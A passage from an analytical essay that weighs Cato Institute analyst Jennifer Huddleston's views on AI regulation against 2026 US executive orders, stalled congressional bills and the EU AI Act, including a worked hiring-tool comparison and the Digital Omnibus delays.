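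She is not simply partisan. She criticised the Trump administration's sudden export controls on Anthropic's models, and a colleague at the Cato Institute credits her and David Inserra with extensive work on how both parties have turned agencies against speech they dislike. In June 2026 she wrote that "a series of impermanent White House executive orders" was the wrong approach to AI, and she made no exception for orders she liked. But her severity varies. She called Biden's order overreach and Trump's "not perfect", and the difference seems to depend more on the direction of the policy than on the source of the power. Most policy analysts do the same, but it makes her constitutional argument less persuasive to people who supported Biden's aims, because they can see that she was gentler when a president bypassed Congress to pursue a policy she favoured.

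### The June 2026 order on model review

The administration's next important order moved some way back towards oversight. The White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony for the first version, but dropped that version in May after what *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as a few last-minute calls. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June without a ceremony.

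Trump's order directed agencies to set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release, so that officials can look for dangerous cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency leads the decision on which models qualify. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports. Still, the law firm Arnold & Porter considered it the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

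Biden's order required companies to share the results of tests they had run themselves. Under the June process, Trump asks for the models themselves, but a company can refuse. In her 2024 testimony, Huddleston objected to government-run red teaming, a description that fits the June process better than Biden's order.

She appears not to have commented on the June order. Juan Londoño of Cato told PBS that it was imperfect but "a step in the right direction". He approved of its being voluntary but worried that it defined the qualifying models too vaguely. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, which is also sceptical of regulation, warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that voluntary review could become gatekeeping in practice, favour established firms and give future administrations leverage over developers.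 A company that sells to the government, or fears an export control, may not feel free to decline. Huddleston raised a similar concern in 2024, when she warned about powers passing to a later president.

Trump signed another order on 29 September, on what the White House called "super intelligence", together with an accord with AI companies. The vice president presented it as a preference for working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Huddleston seems to have published nothing on that order either.

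### Her case for Congress

Two days after the June signing, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill that would write existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Writing for the Cato Institute, Huddleston welcomed the bill "regardless of its specifics", because it showed Congress recognising that neither state laws nor presidential orders should settle the matter. She wrote that "if" there is to be a framework, creating it is Congress's role, but she did not say that the country needs one.

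Besides lasting longer than an order, a statute can preempt state law directly and set limits that agencies may not exceed. *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank close to Cato in outlook, also asked Congress to legislate. But the Obernolte–Trahan draft would be less permanent than her argument suggests. A company planning products for the next decade would get three years of uniform rules and then depend on Congress to renew them.

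The difficulty is that Congress had not enacted a federal AI framework by early December 2026. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September 2026. When Huddleston testified in March 2024, she cited Congress's many bills and hearings as evidence that it was paying attention to AI. That December, a House task force led by Obernolte produced a report with 89 recommendations. In April 2025 Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them. The act shows that Congress can legislate on a particular harm, which is the kind of AI law Huddleston generally prefers.

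Part of the trouble is that the sides want different things from a federal law. In early 2026 the administration sent Congress a proposal to override burdensome state AI laws but leave alone those on fraud, child protection and zoning. A safety group complained that the Obernolte–Trahan draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In October Londoño responded to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell by insisting in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that any federal law must preempt state ones.

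While Congress is deadlocked, developers face no new federal duties, which is roughly what Huddleston's permissionless approach requires. The deadlock is worse for people who think advanced models are dangerous now, and they have good reason to think "leave it to Congress" is easy for her to say. But it also works against what she wants, because states keep writing their own laws while there is no federal one.

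The November 2026 elections changed the prospects for a federal AI framework without making them much clearer. Londoño (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the incoming Congress want heavy regulation but would need to get it past a president who wants light regulation. Londoño sees an opening for a modest compromise. A veto could just as easily leave the country without a federal framework until 2029, with AI policy still based on orders that the next president can cancel on the first day.

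## Her use of the EU AI Act as a warning

The European Union passed a comprehensive AI law while Congress was still debating one, and Huddleston presents Europe as an example to avoid. She has long complained that Europe requires permission first, or permission "of sorts", as PYMNTS put it. In her June 2026 post for the Cato Institute, she added that "a regulatory approach built for one particular technology" can hinder better solutions later.

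Huddleston has written much less about the AI Act itself. In her 2024 testimony, she mentioned only "more regulatory approaches" from which the United States could distinguish itself. In her 2023 essay for the Cato Institute, she wrote that precaution "has often stifled innovation in Europe". Cato also lists a 2023 podcast she made with Caleb O. Brown, "AI Regulation in Europe versus the U.S.", but no transcript seems to be public. She appears to have published no direct critique of the Act's risk categories, so her case against European regulation is general.

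### How the Act sorts AI

The Act sets most duties according to what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. With the dates as amended in 2026, the scheme looks like this:

| Category | Examples | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools | Nobody may sell or use them | February 2025 |
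| High-risk systems in listed areas | Hiring, credit scoring, exam marking | Testing, documentation and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | AI safety components in surgical robots | Similar duties, alongside existing product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
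| Minimal-risk systems | Spam filters, video games | No specific duties | n/a |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |

The Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must evaluate the models, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Biden order. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the Act's threshold but was below Biden's.

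### A hiring tool under both systems

Under the Act, software that reads CVs, scores the applicants and passes the best ones to a recruiter is high-risk. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task can be exempt from this category, unless it profiles people.

Before selling the tool, the developer must identify the risks it poses to applicants and reduce them. The developer must also check that the training data are representative and look for bias in them. It has to document how the tool works and design it to keep logs and to let a recruiter understand and overrule a score. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and later monitoring. The developer then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark found on European toys and appliances, and registers the tool in an EU database.

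The employer has fewer duties than the developer. It must follow the developer's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. A rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

Huddleston would start from existing American law. No federal statute requires the developer to do any of this before launch. The main protection is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. If the tool passes 30 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, below the four-fifths benchmark that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a sign of possible discrimination. A rejected woman can sue without proving intent to discriminate. The employer must then show that the scores are related to the job and consistent with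 business necessity. Even if it does, she can win by showing that it refused to use a less discriminatory method that would have served it as well. Other statutes protect older and disabled applicants.

*Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2024 article on Truth on the Market, cites existing laws of this kind to argue against following Europe, at least for now. Relying on those laws spares the makers of fair tools any cost, but it means that people harmed by unfair tools have to sue.

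But the applicant has to find out first, and she gets only a rejection email, never the selection rates. The European Commission defends the Act by saying that people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision, and that existing law is therefore "insufficient". The Act requires logs and bias checks, which are the kind of evidence an American plaintiff would need.

Courts can also be slow to settle who is responsible under existing law. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had helped reject him for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that employers made those decisions. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Huddleston is willing to see the law clarified, which would help here because Congress could settle the liability of software suppliers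 in a few lines. Federal enforcement has meanwhile weakened. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal results without proof of intent, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

### Whether Europe requires permission

No official has to approve the hiring tool before it goes on sale in Europe. The Cato Institute's 2023 description of a European approach "that requires government approval first" is wrong about most of the Act's high-risk systems. An outside body must check some of them, including certain biometric systems and medical devices that already needed such a check. Permission "of sorts" is more accurate, because the developer must still meet legal conditions before launch.

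The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the Act follows a template from product-safety law. Legislators set broad requirements, standards bodies turn them into technical detail, and manufacturers declare that their products comply. Europe has regulated toys and machinery this way for decades. Kaminski and Selbst (2025), two American law professors, also treat product safety as the core of the Act.

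The comparison is awkward for Huddleston, who welcomed the Obernolte–Trahan draft. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the draft would be more onerous than the EU Act in one respect, because it requires independent assessment where the Act accepts the manufacturer's own declaration. The American requirement covers a few frontier developers, while the European declaration covers thousands of possible products. Still, a reader who associates European law with "permission first" would not expect the stricter check to come from Congress.

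*The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, warns that the law leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers "without adequate oversight". If correct, this criticism would be more damaging than Huddleston's, because the Act could impose paperwork on honest firms and still fail the people it was meant to protect.

The Act is also closer to her own call for rules about particular applications than her general remarks suggest. Its high-risk list consists of uses, and most systems fall outside it. The remaining disagreement is about timing and proof, since Huddleston wants evidence of a clear-cut harm before a new rule, while the EU regulates every hiring tool because such tools, as a class, can do serious damage.

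Her criticism better fits the rules for general-purpose models, which depend on a model's capabilities and computing power rather than its use. The history of these rules also supports her warning about writing law for the technology of the day. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, the Council of Ministers was a week from finalising its draft when ChatGPT appeared. Lawmakers then "bolted" a new section onto the nearly finished law without adapting risk categories designed before generative AI. A permissionless system would have avoided that hurry but left Europe with no specific duties for the most powerful models.

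### The products that came late

Huddleston gives the example that worries about the GDPR at first kept various AI products out of Europe. She names no product, but Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, is a good case for checking her claim. Google opened Bard to American and British users on 21 March 2023 and extended it to about 180 countries and territories on 10 May, leaving out the EU. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Google's main privacy regulator in Europe, said Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU that week without giving the commission an assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch, gave users more information and control over their data, and released Bard in the EU on 13 July, almost four months after its American release.

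So the delay was real, and privacy regulation was at least part of the cause. But Britain kept the GDPR almost word for word after leaving the EU, and British users had Bard on the first day. The difference must have come from how regulators applied the law, or how Google expected them to apply it.

The GDPR is also a general law, not one "built for one particular technology". It covers any handling of personal data, so it applied to chatbots as soon as they arrived. Huddleston recommends that the United States rely on existing general law in the same way. Bard's late arrival shows that general law can also delay a new product, but it is little evidence about the AI Act, which had not yet passed.

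Her side has better evidence than Bard's late release. According to an op-ed for the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation that runs investment conferences, the largest open-source provider held back releases in the EU in 2024 and 2025 for fear of regulation. That provider was Meta, whose licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 barred companies based in the EU from building on the versions that handle images. This did more harm than a late chatbot, because European developers lost a free component for their own products. The AI Act may have been a secondary reason, though, since Axios reported in July 2024 that Meta's main difficulty was how to train on Europeans' data under the GDPR.

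The same op-ed cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 percent of EU and UK developers reported launch delays. The AI Act applies to British firms only if they supply the EU market, so the combined figure can't isolate the Act's effect. Firms in such surveys also have an interest in blaming regulation.

The most careful evidence again concerns privacy law. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but the economists argue that the fall in new apps is the more serious loss because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. If the AI Act discourages small developers in a similar way, the products they would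 have made will never exist, so the damage will be hard to see.

Compliance costs make that plausible. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. A large software company can absorb that easily. In a 2021 study for the Commission, the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that setting up a quality management system from nothing would cost far more, between €193,000 and €330,000. A start-up with one hiring tool has to recover that sum from a single product, while an established rival may already have such a system.

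Europe chose to block some of the lost products. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* describes how the Act lets schools use AI to personalise lessons under strict rules but bans systems that analyse students' emotions, which blocks some pilots that other countries have explored. Huddleston sees this as lost innovation, though many European parents would consider it a benefit.

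### Regulation and Europe's lag

Adam Thierer told a House committee that Europe "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". Huddleston's claim that precaution has "often stifled" innovation is milder, but it still treats regulation as an important cause.

The dates are a problem for the strong version of her argument. Amazon, Google and Facebook were all founded by 2004, and the GDPR did not apply until 2018. The AI Act's high-risk duties are still not in force, so complying with them cannot have caused any past difference between the US and EU economies. Fear of future rules can change investment, as Meta's decisions suggest, but only after the rules are proposed, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Huddleston could point instead to the EU's first data protection directive, from 1995. But in 2000 the EU also gave websites broad protection from liability for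 their users' posts, four years after the similar American law she admires.

Anu Bradford, a Finnish-born law professor at Columbia University, offered other explanations in a 2024 law review article. She attributed the gap mainly to Europe's divided market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, aversion to risk, and difficulty attracting foreign talent. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, found in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that the EU raised 5 percent of the world's venture capital funds and the United States 52 percent. Regulation could explain part of this tenfold difference, because investors follow opportunity, but it's hard to see how privacy rules could account for most of it.

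Draghi also criticized regulation. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he argued that the burden falls hardest on small firms. Part of his complaint was that national authorities apply common rules differently, which is also a problem of Europe's divided market. This complicates Huddleston's use of Europe as a warning, because she fears a patchwork of state laws in America, and the EU adopted the AI Act partly to prevent a patchwork among its 27 members. A company that satisfies the Act can sell its hiring tool across the EU, and Huddleston would like American companies to be able to sell across the states in the same way.

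*The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), a paper for Carnegie Europe, concludes that Europe needs more investment and its own digital infrastructure, and warns that deregulation could weaken democratic oversight. On the evidence, regulation has probably deprived Europe of some products and small firms, but capital and market size explain more of the lead that American companies built before 2018. Nobody has reliably estimated how much each factor contributed.

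### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In 2026 the EU itself decided that the Act's timetable was unworkable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for hiring tools and other listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

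The lawmakers also eased some duties. Small and medium-sized firms may now use a simplified quality management system, which was previously open only to the smallest firms. Machinery is now covered mostly by its own safety law. Companies must now "support" their employees' AI literacy, whereas the original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of it.

Other changes in the Omnibus increase regulation. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator only if it foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to fine companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models, and to inspect their premises. The Omnibus also kept the core requirements for high-risk systems, and an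 article in the National Law Review warns companies against reading it as a broad pause.

Under a transitional rule, if the hiring tool's maker first sells it in the EU before 2 December 2027, the maker can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk duties. A significant design change after that date makes all of those duties apply. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.) Developers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements, including ones that would make the tool fairer. Huddleston's warning that rules written for today's technology can block a better version applies here, although she doesn't seem to have commented on this provision.

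The official explanation for the delay is that standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance "heavier than expected". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, supports this, reporting that Europe's standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and another that August. Without standards, the developer of a hiring tool would have had to guess how much testing for bias was enough.

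Pressure from business and from Washington probably mattered as well. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In November the Commission proposed a delay. Missing standards could explain the change, but they were already missing when it first refused. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* also reports that American state lawmakers on a study tour found many European officials themselves in favour of lighter rules.

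The delay partly supports Huddleston's argument. European legislators set binding dates for technical requirements that nobody had yet written, and the experts could not write them in time. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. This is a good example of the gap she describes between the speed of law and the speed of technology. The delay doesn't show that the requirements would do harm, because no company has yet had to meet them, and the lawmakers who postponed them chose to keep them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees with Huddleston that the Act overregulates, and for that reason calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".
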